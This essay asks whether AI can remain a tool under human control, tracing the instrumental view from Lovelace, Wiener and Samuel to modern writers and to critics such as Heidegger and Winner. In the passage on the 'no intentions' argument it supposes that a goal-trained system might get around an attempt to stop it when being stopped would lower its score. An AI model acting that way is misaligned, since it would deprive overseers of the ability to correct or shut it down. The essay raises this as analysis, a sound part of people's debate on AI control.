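# Can Algorithms and AI Be Kept as Tools Under Human Direction?

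## What it means to call an algorithm a tool

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that the heads of several AI companies disagreed publicly in November 2026 over whether AI "should be just a tool", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treated the phrase as an empty slogan.

The idea that technology is a tool is much older than AI. Philosophers call it the instrumental view of technology, or instrumentalism. It holds that a technology is a means to ends that humans set, and that the humans who make and use it determine its results. Most people hold this view without having argued for it. Andrew Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, calls it "a kind of spontaneous product of our civilization". Few people object to applying it to a hammer, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot or the software that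 orders a social media feed, because nobody at the company writes the specific sentence or picks the specific video that a user sees.

### Three claims in one word

Santibáñez Guerrero (2022), in *El debate en torno a la noción instrumental de tecnología*, finds the same features wherever writers treat technology as a tool. People make the thing to solve a problem. Its makers have full control of it. And it is morally and politically neutral, because responsibility for its use lies with whoever uses it. For AI this comes to three claims:

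- **Purpose:** humans decide what the system is for.
- **Outcome:** humans determine what the system does.
- **Responsibility:** humans answer for what the system does.

Someone who calls AI "just a tool" usually means all of these at once, but any one of them can be false while the others are true. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, recounts how the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the story of King Midas to show what a badly stated goal can do. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His food, drink and family turned to gold, and he began to starve. Midas chose the purpose and was to blame for the outcome, but he neither foresaw nor wanted it.

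It can also be unclear who should answer for harm done by a machine operating without direct human control. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In 2018, an experimental self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat inside. Nyholm writes that the driver seems not to have had enough control to prevent the death. Such a gap can arise even if the machine has no purpose of its own.

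The purpose claim would fail if training left a system with a goal nobody chose. Even then, its engineers might notice the goal, switch the system off in time and accept the blame for any damage.

Whether humans set a system's purpose and determine its behaviour is a question of fact, while who is responsible for the system is partly something people decide. A legislature can make a dog's owner liable for a bite that the owner neither ordered nor expected, and it could do the same to the owner of a chatbot. So showing that someone is legally responsible for a system doesn't show that anyone controls it.

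### Specifying, predicting and correcting

"Control" can also mean several things: specifying what a system should do, predicting what it will do, correcting or stopping it when it does something else, or some combination of these. Nyholm divides control more finely into five aspects. The system follows one's wishes or instructions, and one can understand it, monitor it, intervene in it, and change it or shut it down. The first aspect belongs to specifying, the second makes prediction possible, and the other three belong to correction.

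All of these come in degrees. Nyholm also distinguishes direct from indirect control. A driver who turns the steering wheel has direct control of the car, while a passenger who tells a chauffeur where to go has indirect control, which lasts only as long as the chauffeur is willing and able to follow instructions. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps it in bad weather and when tired, but a poor driver keeps it only in good conditions. A company that has tested its software only under ordinary conditions may, without knowing it, have control that would fail under harder ones.

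The parts can partly substitute for one another. A passenger who cannot predict the chauffeur's route can still tell him to stop. In a 1960 passage that Nyholm quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". The less people can correct a machine, the more exactly they have to specify what it should do. Conversely, a vague instruction does little harm if somebody is watching and can step in before the damage is done.

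### Whose control?

Saying that humans control an algorithm doesn't specify which humans. The controller could be the developer who builds the system, the company that runs it, the person who uses it, or the public acting through law. Amodei gives nearly the same list in his post from the November dispute, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He expects society, government, AI companies and individual consumers each to make some of the decisions about what to automate, and he thinks no single decision-maker should make them all.

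One controller can have a great deal of control while another has none. For example, a bank that puts a chatbot on its website may well rent the underlying language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, from a developer. The bank adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the chatbot receives before the customer types anything. The developer shaped the model's general behavior but may not know the bank's instructions. The bank writes those instructions but usually cannot rebuild the model. The customer typically sees neither the training nor the instructions, and can only rephrase the question or leave. A regulator has real power to correct problems because it can fine the bank or forbid the service, but it can rarely predict the chatbot's next answer.

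Jon Dron argues in *Just a metatool?* that Amazon's search could match a shopper's request exactly, but its main job is to push things Amazon would like the shopper to buy. If it is anyone's tool, it is Amazon's. He contrasts it with a search for a file on one's own computer, where failing to find the file means the tool is broken. On his account, whether humans control Amazon's search depends on which humans are meant, since Amazon controls it and the shopper does not.

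However, control does not always go to the company. Feenberg points out that the Internet's designers did not plan for email. Skilled users introduced it, and it became the network's most used function.

This exposes a weakness in the instrumental view as Santibáñez Guerrero sets it out, where the makers have the control and the users carry the responsibility. The mismatch is harmless with a hammer, because the person swinging it controls it. It matters with a feed, because the company decides what the viewer can click on.

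### Written rules and trained models

An algorithm, such as long division, is a list of definite steps that turns an input into an output. In ordinary programming, a person writes the steps. *What is deep learning*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, gives the example of Ada Lovelace, who wrote instructions for the Analytical Engine in the nineteenth century. In machine learning, people instead supply the data and the answers they want, and the computer works out the rules that connect them.

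A programmer can build a junk mail filter by writing a rule, such as one that blocks every message containing the words "free money", or by training a program on examples. To train one, she might collect a hundred thousand messages that people have already marked as junk or not junk. She starts with a program full of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. The program sorts some messages, a formula measures how badly it did, and a procedure adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of repetitions, the program sorts junk mail well. The result is a trained model, whose rules exist only as a mass of numbers that no person wrote.

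The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or, as with the count of errors here, pushes down. Often designers can't measure what they care about, so they pick a measurable stand-in, called a proxy.

Suppose a video platform wants its users to be glad they came. It cannot measure gladness, so it measures viewing time, and it ranks each video by this product:

expected viewing time = probability of a click × minutes watched after a click

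Suppose a formula ranks videos by multiplying the chance of a click by the minutes a viewer is expected to watch. Video A has a 50 per cent chance of a click and holds people for two minutes, so it scores 1. Video B has a 10 per cent chance and holds people for twenty minutes, so it scores 2 and goes to the top. Humans chose the formula, but a trained model produced the estimates, and nobody at the company decided that this viewer should see video B. The formula also doesn't distinguish twenty minutes of pleasure from twenty minutes of irritation. When watch time differs from what the designers wanted, the system can do very well on its objective without achieving their aim.

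Training therefore affects some parts of control more than others. With written rules, an engineer can in principle find the line that produced a result, though in a large program that may take her weeks. With a trained model, engineers specify behavior less precisely, by choosing the data and objective. Prediction suffers most. Nyholm notes that some systems are black boxes because people cannot fully understand the patterns inside them. Testing makes up for part of this loss. For example, a company may know that its filter errs on one message in a thousand, but not which message it will get wrong next. Engineers can still largely correct a model by retraining it, filtering its output or turning it off, provided that somebody notices the fault.

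### Tools, appliances and agents

A tool serves a purpose someone else has chosen and does not pursue goals of its own. Dron, who studies learning and technology, defines a tool more strictly as an object that extends what an actor can do and that the actor uses, for a purpose, to perform organised actions that change something else. A dish sponge meets this definition, but a dishwasher does not, because the machine does the organising once someone has loaded it. Dron calls it an appliance. For a similar reason, he argues that generative AI is not a tool. In his view, the prompt is the tool, and the system does the work by itself in ways that people neither designed nor can follow. He compares the system to a sheepdog and proposes the word "metatool" for something that uses tools to do people's bidding.

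Dron rejects only half of the instrumental view. He accepts the purpose claim, since he holds that generative AI acts on its users' intentions and has none of its own, but he disputes the outcome claim. He worries that the word "tool" leads people to overrate their own part in the result.

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a human deciding each step. Nyholm reports a broader definition from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent perceives its environment and acts in pursuit of goals. Such agents range from devices that react to a stimulus in one fixed way to systems that improve with experience.

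A program can be both a tool and an agent. One that books a whole journey after a single request is an agent, and it is also a tool as long as the journey is the one the traveller wanted. The two roles start to conflict when the program pursues a goal of its own.

### Feenberg's table

Feenberg sorts theories of technology by two questions. The first is whether technology is neutral, so that means and ends are separate, or whether the means bring values with them. The second is whether people can decide how technology will develop or whether its development follows its own laws.

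| | **Autonomous** | **Humanly controlled** |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Determinism: technical advance drives history and society adapts | Instrumentalism: technology is a means to whatever ends people choose |
| **Value-laden** | Substantivism: technology imposes a way of life | Critical theory: people can choose which values to build in |

The American saying that Feenberg cites, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people," expresses instrumentalism. A gun works equally well for a bank robber and a police officer.

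Determinists agree that technology is neutral but deny that people control it. Feenberg's example is Japan after 1868, when the government set out to import Western technology while keeping Japanese values. The technology soon seemed to undermine the values it was supposed to serve.

According to substantivism, technology is more like a religion than like money. Money can serve almost any way of life, but on this theory people who adopt technology also adopt a life devoted to efficiency and power, whatever else they intended. Martin Heidegger is the best-known exponent of substantivism, and Langdon Winner's idea of "autonomous technology" is close to it.

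Critical theory is Feenberg's own position. He grants that technology carries values, but says that different designs carry different values and that people can choose among them. This choice is about which technologies a society has, whereas the instrumentalist focuses on how people use each tool. For example, a society with guns in every house differs from a disarmed one even if no particular gun has a purpose of its own, and a legislature can decide which to have.

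The table fits the older debate well but the AI debate only in part, because of the word "autonomous". Feenberg applies it to the development of technology as a whole. He says humans remain involved in that development, and the question is whether they are free to choose the next step. In robotics the word describes a single machine. *Instrumental Robots*, a paper on responsibility for such machines, uses it for systems that perform their given tasks more or less without human intervention. Many AI researchers worry about another possibility, that the artefact itself pursues goals, perhaps ones that nobody gave it. Neither meaning covers this possibility, and it fits no cell of the table. The worry dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing, whom Nyholm quotes, wrote that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

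Either kind of lost control can occur without the other. Companies in a race might be unable to slow down even if every model they built obeyed its users perfectly, and Feenberg would count that as autonomous technology. A society might also choose each step freely and still build a machine that worked against it. The two kinds may now be starting to occur together. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that each version speeds up the development of the next. This makes it a little less obvious that technology does not make itself, which Feenberg could take for granted in 2003.

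### A thermostat, a video feed and a chatbot

A thermostat meets all three claims. The occupant chooses 20 degrees. One written rule turns the heating on below that temperature and off above it, so anybody can predict what the device will do, and anybody can switch it off. If the pipes freeze, either the occupant set it badly or the manufacturer sold a faulty one. The thermostat also counts as a very simple agent under Russell and Norvig's broad definition, so that label doesn't settle whether something is a tool. It uses the temperature at its sensor as a proxy for the temperature of the room, so a thermostat hung above a radiator will leave the room cold.

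The purpose claim still holds for a video feed, but the purpose is the company's, and the viewer may have come for something else, such as a recipe. The outcome claim holds more weakly, because employees chose the objective and can change it, but a trained model determines what appears on each screen. Responsibility is therefore spread among more parties, so the company can blame the person who made the video or the viewer who played it, and either of them can blame the ranking.

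Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine. The user brings one purpose, the company's system prompt adds another, and the developer's training has built in general habits, such as advising people to see a doctor. The model produces an answer that no person wrote, and the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. Developers can test how often such answers are bad, but they cannot read each one before the user does. If the answer does harm, the user, the company or the developer could be blamed, or no one. If the chatbot can also cancel the prescription, it is an agent in the full sense, and people who accept the earlier points about the thermostat and the feed will disagree about whether its goals are still only the ones humans gave it.

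Four positions divide the debate:

- AI is an instrument, and humans set its ends.
- No technology is a neutral instrument, and AI is no exception.
- AI is an agent, and control is passing to it.
- AI can stay a tool, but only if people deliberately limit it.

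## The view that AI is an instrument and humans set its ends

People viewed computers as instruments before computers existed. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never finished. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published her translation of a French article about it, with long notes of her own. In Note G, the last of these *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She thought it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. It could follow a mathematical analysis but could not discover one, so its job was to help people use what they already knew.

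Lovelace nevertheless had high hopes for such machines. According to a poster from the University of Oslo Library, she wanted one that could write words, make pictures and play music. In a passage quoted in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*, she also expected the engine to affect science, because people would have to rearrange their formulas to suit it and would then see them in a new light. But on her account, the new ideas would still come from people.

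More than a century later, Alan Turing (1950) answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He granted that the evidence of her time gave her no reason to expect more of a machine, but said that machines often surprised him. He thought that people who ruled out such surprises wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can write every line of a program and still be unable to say what it will do, because working that out by hand might take years.

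Turing's other answer matters more for modern AI. He proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. The teacher would often know very little about what went on inside it, though he might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Lovelace's remark doesn't fit such a machine well, because a teacher who knows how to order it to learn may not know how to order it to do what it has learned.

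### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

By 1960 a checkers-playing machine of roughly this kind existed. Wiener (1960) used it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that May, to argue against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He also rejected the conclusion that, he wrote, people often drew from this belief, that a man-made machine must always stay open to human interference.

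A simple game program gives a fixed weight to each of several factors, such as the number of pieces it has and how freely they can move. It scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. The checkers program also stopped from time to time to review the record of past games and work out which weights would have matched wins best. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it, though it was still clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout. Wiener concluded that such machines escape "the completely effective control" of their makers, even though the makers chose every factor that the machines consider.

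Wiener's main argument was that a machine can act too fast for people to correct it, even if it is no cleverer than they are. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but they might do so only after it had finished its task, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver can react. He compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he can't sense his body's position. An off switch helps only if someone learns in time that he should use it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner could stop it at any time, but he could still go bankrupt with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

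He also worried about machines that faithfully pursue the wrong purpose, a problem the story of Midas illustrates. His gravest example was nuclear war. No army could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so the machine would have to learn from war games. If the game's scoring was a very bad proxy for what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

Wiener expected these problems to get worse as machines improved, and he compared them to a contradiction in slavery. The owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

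The man whom the checkers program had beaten was Arthur Samuel of IBM. He replied in *Science* that September with what he called a refutation. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of it. A machine, Samuel wrote, is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in.
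2. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified.
3. It cannot do anything until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
4. So it cannot acquire purposes of its own, and people remain in charge.

Samuel added that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. Some of his colleagues came close to the second belief. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*, reports that the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon considered people no more or less determinate than computers. But Wiener's argument required neither belief. He claimed that people might fail to foresee what a machine would do, or fail to stop it in time, and this can happen even if the machine has no will.

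Burck also gives a fuller version of Samuel's case. Samuel expected programs that would modify their own rules, program other machines and even design more powerful ones. But he argued that people would first have to show a machine how to do these things, which would require a still greater understanding of their own. He also denied that his program's victories made it superior to him. It used only techniques that a person could know, he said, and won only because it could do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This is a fair defence of the human intellect, but it also supports Wiener, because if checking a machine's reasoning takes years, nobody can check it before the machine acts.

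Samuel never changed his mind. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writings as showing "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and complained that people who shared Wiener's views were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the danger came from human stupidity embodied in machines, not from any will of the machines' own.

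But Wiener hadn't moved very far from that position. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger of computers getting the upper hand was essentially one of intellectual laziness. So the two men largely agreed that people would be at fault if something went wrong. This reassured Samuel but not Wiener, who thought the people at fault might find out too late.

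### Samuel's premises and trained models

Samuel wrote when most programs consisted of rules that a person had written. Of his claims, the denial that machines have a will has held up best, because nothing in the way engineers train a model shows that the model wants anything.

His claim that people put in everything that comes out of a machine is ambiguous. Everything a trained model produces does result from its program, its data, its inputs and perhaps some random numbers, all of which trace back to people in some way. But the claim is reassuring only if "put in" means that somebody knew what they were putting in. A company that trains a model on a billion web pages has put in text that its staff have almost entirely never read.

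*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that learned a strategy its programmer did not have. Samuel gave it a method for learning and a list of features that probably mattered in the game, but their correct weights were "unknown and unspecified". The program found the weights by playing.

Samuel's claim about intentions holds in part. People still choose the objective, and whatever a system does to increase it derives, in a sense, from that choice. But Samuel had picked the features himself, so he could look at the finished weights and see how much weight his program gave each one. In a modern language model, training produces the features as well. Researchers can recover some of them by studying the finished model, but no one has a complete list. The model's "subsidiary intentions", to use Samuel's phrase, no longer follow from rules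 that anyone wrote down.

His claim that a machine needs instructions on how to proceed is also now only partly true. Engineers instruct a language model how to learn, but not how to translate Finnish into Korean, which it can do even if none of them speaks either language.

The premise about understanding has fared worst. Samuel told *Fortune* that teaching a machine to be intelligent seemed to require "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than the machine would have. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He guessed that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

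The same article describes an early brain-like machine, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built at Cornell. It learned to recognise letters and numbers by strengthening the connections that led to correct answers. Today's language models descend from that research. They are not copies of the brain, so Samuel's exception doesn't strictly cover them, but engineers built them without first acquiring the understanding he thought they would need. He also held that people's control of a mechanical brain would grow only as far as their understanding did. If he was right about that, his argument now gives a reason to doubt that people have much control of them.

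### The modern case

People who hold this view today rely less on how programs work. Several start from what it takes to be an agent or to have a purpose.

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, disputes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines currently cannot do these things. She also thinks AI isn't a colleague, because collaboration requires partners of similar status who are capable of comparable intentions and responsibility. In her view, only the human acts, using AI as a tool.

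The argument is valid, but it depends on a demanding definition of "agent". Engineers would usually call a program that books a journey an agent, whether or not it reflects on itself. Margaryan and an engineer could therefore agree about everything the program does and still disagree about what to call it. Her second premise is also limited to present machines by the word "currently", and it might not hold for future ones.

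She cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who hold that developers should build AI as intelligent tools that help people flourish, not as substitutes for human agency. They start from Aristotle's idea that people live well by exercising their own powers of reason and social life. An AI system that helps a woman think through a decision supports this, but one that makes the decision for her takes away part of what made her life go well, even if it decides correctly. So for Ober and Tasioulas, the case for tools would still hold even if a machine met all of Margaryan's criteria.

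Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, argues in an essay for the Internet Governance Project that only living things can have values or preferences. To count as alive, a machine would have to secure its own energy and materials, act to preserve itself, and reproduce. Computers depend on people for all of this, and they have an off switch. Mueller concludes that they have no purposes and that humans decide what tasks AI performs. In his view, greater intelligence would not change this, and he notes that cockroaches compete with humans for resources despite lacking intelligence. He thinks a government worried about a rival form of life should watch biotechnology laboratories and leave software developers alone.

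Mueller also distinguishes three orders of control. The first is control by a single person or machine pursuing a purpose, as when a guided missile homes in on the target its user designated. The second arises among many people who depend on one another, through prices, languages and laws, for example. The third is public policy, which intervenes in the other two. He places AI in the first and second orders. This is more realistic than picturing one person holding one tool, but it also makes "human control" mean less, because people setting prices can together produce a recession that none of them chose.

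The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks the important fact about robots is that people own them. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that people are wholly responsible for robots because they design, manufacture, own and operate them, and determine what they do, either directly or by deciding how they will learn. People should therefore build and treat robots as owned artefacts, not as companions with claims of their own. Otherwise, Bryson fears, people will give machines the care they owe one another, and manufacturers will be able to shift blame onto their products. Wiener's remark about slavery poses a difficulty for her view, because he doubted that a servant could be both highly intelligent and completely obedient. She can answer that engineers should not build disobedient machines, but she would then be conceding that owning a machine is not enough to control it.

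Ben Shneiderman, who studies how people use computers, argues that a good product can have a high level of both automation and human control. Many engineers have assumed that more automation means less control, but Shneiderman treats them as separate scales. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and can override the settings. If Shneiderman is right, designers can build powerful automation without building artificial teammates.

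In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) shares most of Shneiderman's goals but thinks that focusing on one user with a powerful tool leaves out the organisation around them. Managers issue rules for using a system, but the rules matter only as far as staff adopt them in everyday practice, and staff also develop conventions that nobody planned. An employee could fully control her own tool while her employer had little control over the combined effects of all its tools.

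In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an advance in AI methods changes little until companies turn it into products and people and organisations then change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to rearrange the whole production line around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They conclude that institutions will have time to govern it with familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. In a guide to the essay published later in 2025, they explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

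This is a direct reply to Wiener, since on this view society as a whole doesn't have to react at the machine's speed. The argument is persuasive for hospitals and power stations. Software companies seem to move faster, judging by how much of its own code Anthropic now has Claude write. The argument is also weaker for feeds and chatbots that already have hundreds of millions of users, because a company can change its ranking formula without waiting for other organizations to change how they work.

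### From "no intentions" to "under control"

Most of these arguments support the purpose claim but don't prove the outcome claim. To get from "it has no intentions" to "we control what it does", they need the further premise that a thing without intentions does what its makers or owners intend.

That premise is false. A wildfire has no intentions, and the camper who lit it doesn't control it. Mueller himself gives another counterexample, autonomous weapons such as the drones that attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020, which could operate without a data link to any operator. He grants that such a weapon can get "out of control" and kill people nobody meant to kill, but says the same is true of a high-speed train. He argues that people are still responsible because they made the weapon and defined its targets. He may well be right, but he is defending the responsibility claim and giving up the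 outcome claim.

The inference also fails in the other direction, since something can have intentions and still be under someone's control. Nyholm's chauffeur has intentions of his own, but his passenger still has indirect control of the car.

A train has no intentions, so it has no motive to hide its faults or resist repair. Engineers can treat its failures as accidents and prevent them with tests and brakes. If AI is like this, then controlling it is ordinary engineering, however difficult. But a system can act like an opponent without meeting Margaryan's criteria for agency. Samuel's checkers program wanted nothing, and it still blocked his best moves. A system trained to reach some goal might similarly get around an attempt to stop it if being stopped would lower its score. Whether or not a system has a mind, engineers have to find out how it behaves under pressure.

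A better argument for the outcome claim appeals to skill. In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. The robot draws a single line well enough but produces unexpected results when asked for anything complicated. The painter gradually learns what each command does, until the robot is just another tool, like a brush. A bystander who lacks this knowledge sees two artists at work. Holtgrave concludes that people who call AI an agent often do so because they do not know how to use it, and blaming its agency for a bad result does not teach them how.

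Holtgrave considers two objections. The first is that AI systems are black boxes. He replies that a photographer doesn't need to know the physics of a camera to get the picture she wants, and that researchers may yet explain what happens inside these systems. The second is that AI can give different outputs for the same input. He replies that people can intend a result that depends partly on chance, as they do when they throw dice.

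These replies work for the painter, who can see when a picture has gone wrong, throw it away and try again. They work less well for other uses. Someone who throws a die knows it will show a number from one to six, but someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice doesn't know the range of possible answers. Practice also requires a device that stays the same, and a company can replace the model behind its chatbot overnight. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, points out that someone cutting wood with a saw does much of the work herself, whereas a chatbot user contributes little beyond the prompt and often can't tell whether the result is what she wanted.

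Guest agrees with Mueller that there are always humans behind the machine. She defines AI as a relationship in which people hand over some of their mental labour to a device, and she argues that chatbots depend on a great deal of hidden work, including that of low-paid workers who refine the outputs. But people can be involved in a system without controlling it. A worker who corrects a chatbot's answers all day helps shape it but does not choose its purpose or know what answers the next user will get.

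### "Tool" as a rule for builders

Holders of the view can reply that these objections address only part of it. When they call AI a tool, they are partly saying how people should build it and who should answer for it. Margaryan writes that AI "should remain firmly under human control", and Ober, Tasioulas and Bryson also write about what people should do. Narayanan and Kapoor are the most explicit, presenting "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

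If the view is a norm that humans should set AI's ends, many failures of human control do not refute it, just as speeding drivers do not refute the speed limit. If a feed does things its designers never wanted, someone who holds the view can say that the designers built it badly or should not have released it.

Mueller defends the norm on practical grounds. He argues that loose talk about autonomous machines draws attention away from the organisations that deploy them and their incentives. A company has more reason to test its chatbot before release if it expects to pay for any harm the chatbot does than if it can blame an independent agent. This holds even when nobody at the company could have predicted the particular answer that caused the harm, though philosophers who worry about responsibility gaps doubt that blame is always fair in such cases.

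However, someone who says that humans ought to control AI cannot offer this as evidence that they do. "It's just a tool" sounds reassuring as a description of a machine, but if it is a norm, the machine's builders have to work to meet it. Herrmann describes two ways an organisation might do so. It can use only systems that have proved reliable, or it can use less reliable ones under strict human supervision. Either way, it gives up some of the speed or convenience that made the system attractive, and a competitor may not make the same sacrifice.

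Proponents of the norm also have to specify which humans it applies to. Calling a hammer or a gun a tool usually puts the responsibility on the user. Mueller puts it on the people who program and deploy a system, which for a feed or a chatbot would mean the company. But a company's lawyer could also call the system a tool to argue that the user is responsible.

Margaryan also warns that if AI systems are tools, people must take care not to depend too much on them, or on the logic they encode, which may reduce people's autonomy and exploit their attention. This warning is in tension with the rest of her case, because ordinary tools such as hammers are not usually thought to encode a logic that their users have to resist.

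## The view that no technology is a neutral instrument

Several philosophers think that even ordinary tools encode such a logic. They reject the instrumental view's assumption that people bring purposes to a tool and that using it leaves those purposes unchanged. Their reasons are quite different, so an objection that defeats one of their arguments may not defeat the others.

### What things appear to be for

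In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepted the usual definition of technology as a means to an end that people set, and agreed that it fits even a jet aircraft. But he thought a definition could be correct without showing what matters most about a thing, and that people who regard technology as neutral are blind to what it does to them. The essay dates from 1954, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025).

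Heidegger compared an old windmill with a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The windmill's sails turn when the wind blows, and the miller stores none of the wind's energy. At the plant, engineers dam the river to supply pressure on demand, and people come to see the river as a source of power. Heidegger granted that the Rhine may still be a river in a landscape, but only as a sight for tour groups sent by the vacation industry. He called anything people see this way "standing-reserve", a stock ready for further use, and he called the whole outlook "Enframing". In his view, people take part in this outlook but did not create it, so they can't master it as they might master a machine.

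People can become stock too. Heidegger's example was a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather but now works for the lumber industry, whether he knows it or not. The industry needs cellulose to make paper for newspapers and magazines, which lead the public to accept what they print, so that opinion also becomes available on demand.

A social media feed fits this description rather well. The platform sells its viewers' time to advertisers, so it treats their free evenings as inventory. A user who photographs her dinner before eating it has started to see dinner as material for a post, though she probably didn't join the platform for that reason.

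Heidegger draws too sharp a contrast between old and new technology, since millers dammed streams to store water power long before anyone built a turbine. A more serious problem is that Enframing covers all modern technology alike. It does not distinguish a feed that shows friends' posts chronologically from one that ranks them by expected viewing time, because both treat posts as stock. Heidegger denied that people are doomed to this outlook. 1000-Word Philosophy takes him to mean that they can become free by learning to put technology aside, as someone might put away a phone on a first date. That may be good advice for people using technology, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between two designs.

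### Demands on the people who run a system

The French thinker Jacques Ellul held that technical methods have good and bad effects of their own, regardless of how people use them or what they intend. He rejected the familiar example of a knife, which can kill, cook or cure depending on how it is used. Winner took up a related theme in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and summarised the theory in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). According to this theory, large technical systems gather momentum, societies respond to what the systems need, and people adapt their ends to the means they have. For example, a town might build a power station to supply its factories, and later look for factories to use up the power.

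Winner takes an early version of the argument from Friedrich Engels. In 1872 Engels asked his anarchist opponents to suppose that the revolution had happened and the workers owned the cotton mills. The cotton would still have to pass through a series of operations at the steam engine's pace. The workers would still have to keep fixed hours and obey whoever coordinated the work, or production would stop. Engels concluded that a big factory's machinery is "much more despotic" than small capitalists had ever been.

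If Engels was right, people must still work as a machine requires even when they own it. But Winner distinguishes two claims that writers on this subject often confuse: that a technology requires a certain social arrangement, and that it is only strongly compatible with one. He thinks the atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command under any government. The case of railways is less clear. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that they could not have run safely without a hierarchy of managers, but other writers point to Swedish car assembly teams and worker-managed factories in Yugoslavia as signs that complex production can work with less hierarchy. Winner leaves the question open. He adds that people often cite practical necessity to end an argument about justice, by saying that something is "no way to run a railroad".

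The same distinction applies to feeds. A platform that receives millions of posts an hour can't employ people to arrange them for each user, so it needs some automatic rule. Ranking by expected viewing time suits a company that earns its money from advertising, but the volume of posts doesn't require it. An executive who says a large platform has to rank this way may be describing what its business model requires, and people could change that model.

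### Designs that settle political questions

Winner's best-known argument is that choosing a particular design can settle a dispute over power, much as passing a law can. He says people are freest to choose when a technology is new, because investment and habit later make the design hard to change.

In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000, to get rid of the union that his skilled workers had organised. The machines made worse castings than those workers had, and at a higher price, and the company abandoned them after three years. By then they had achieved McCormick's purpose, although they would count as a failure if judged only by output.

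An instrumentalist can easily accept this story, because McCormick had a purpose and the machines served it. It shows only that a machine's purpose may differ from its apparent use. The tomato harvester is a harder case, because it helped determine who would grow tomatoes, though its developers seem not to have intended this. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s, and bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes to survive it. It cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far as Winner knew, nobody had alleged a plot. Friedland and Barton, who studied the controversy, cleared the developers of any wish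 to concentrate the industry.

### The dispute over the low bridges

Winner's most famous example is also his most doubtful. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s onwards, built about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the curb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Winner wrote that Moses wanted to keep poor and Black people, who relied on public transport, away from places such as Jones Beach.

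The story comes from Robert Caro's biography of Moses. Joerges (1999) writes in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that Caro relied on interviews with Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, and Lee Koppelman, a planner who spoke almost half a century after the event. Joerges rejects the story and traces how other scholars embellished it. One version describes Moses as an architect and his parkways as the only roads to the beach.

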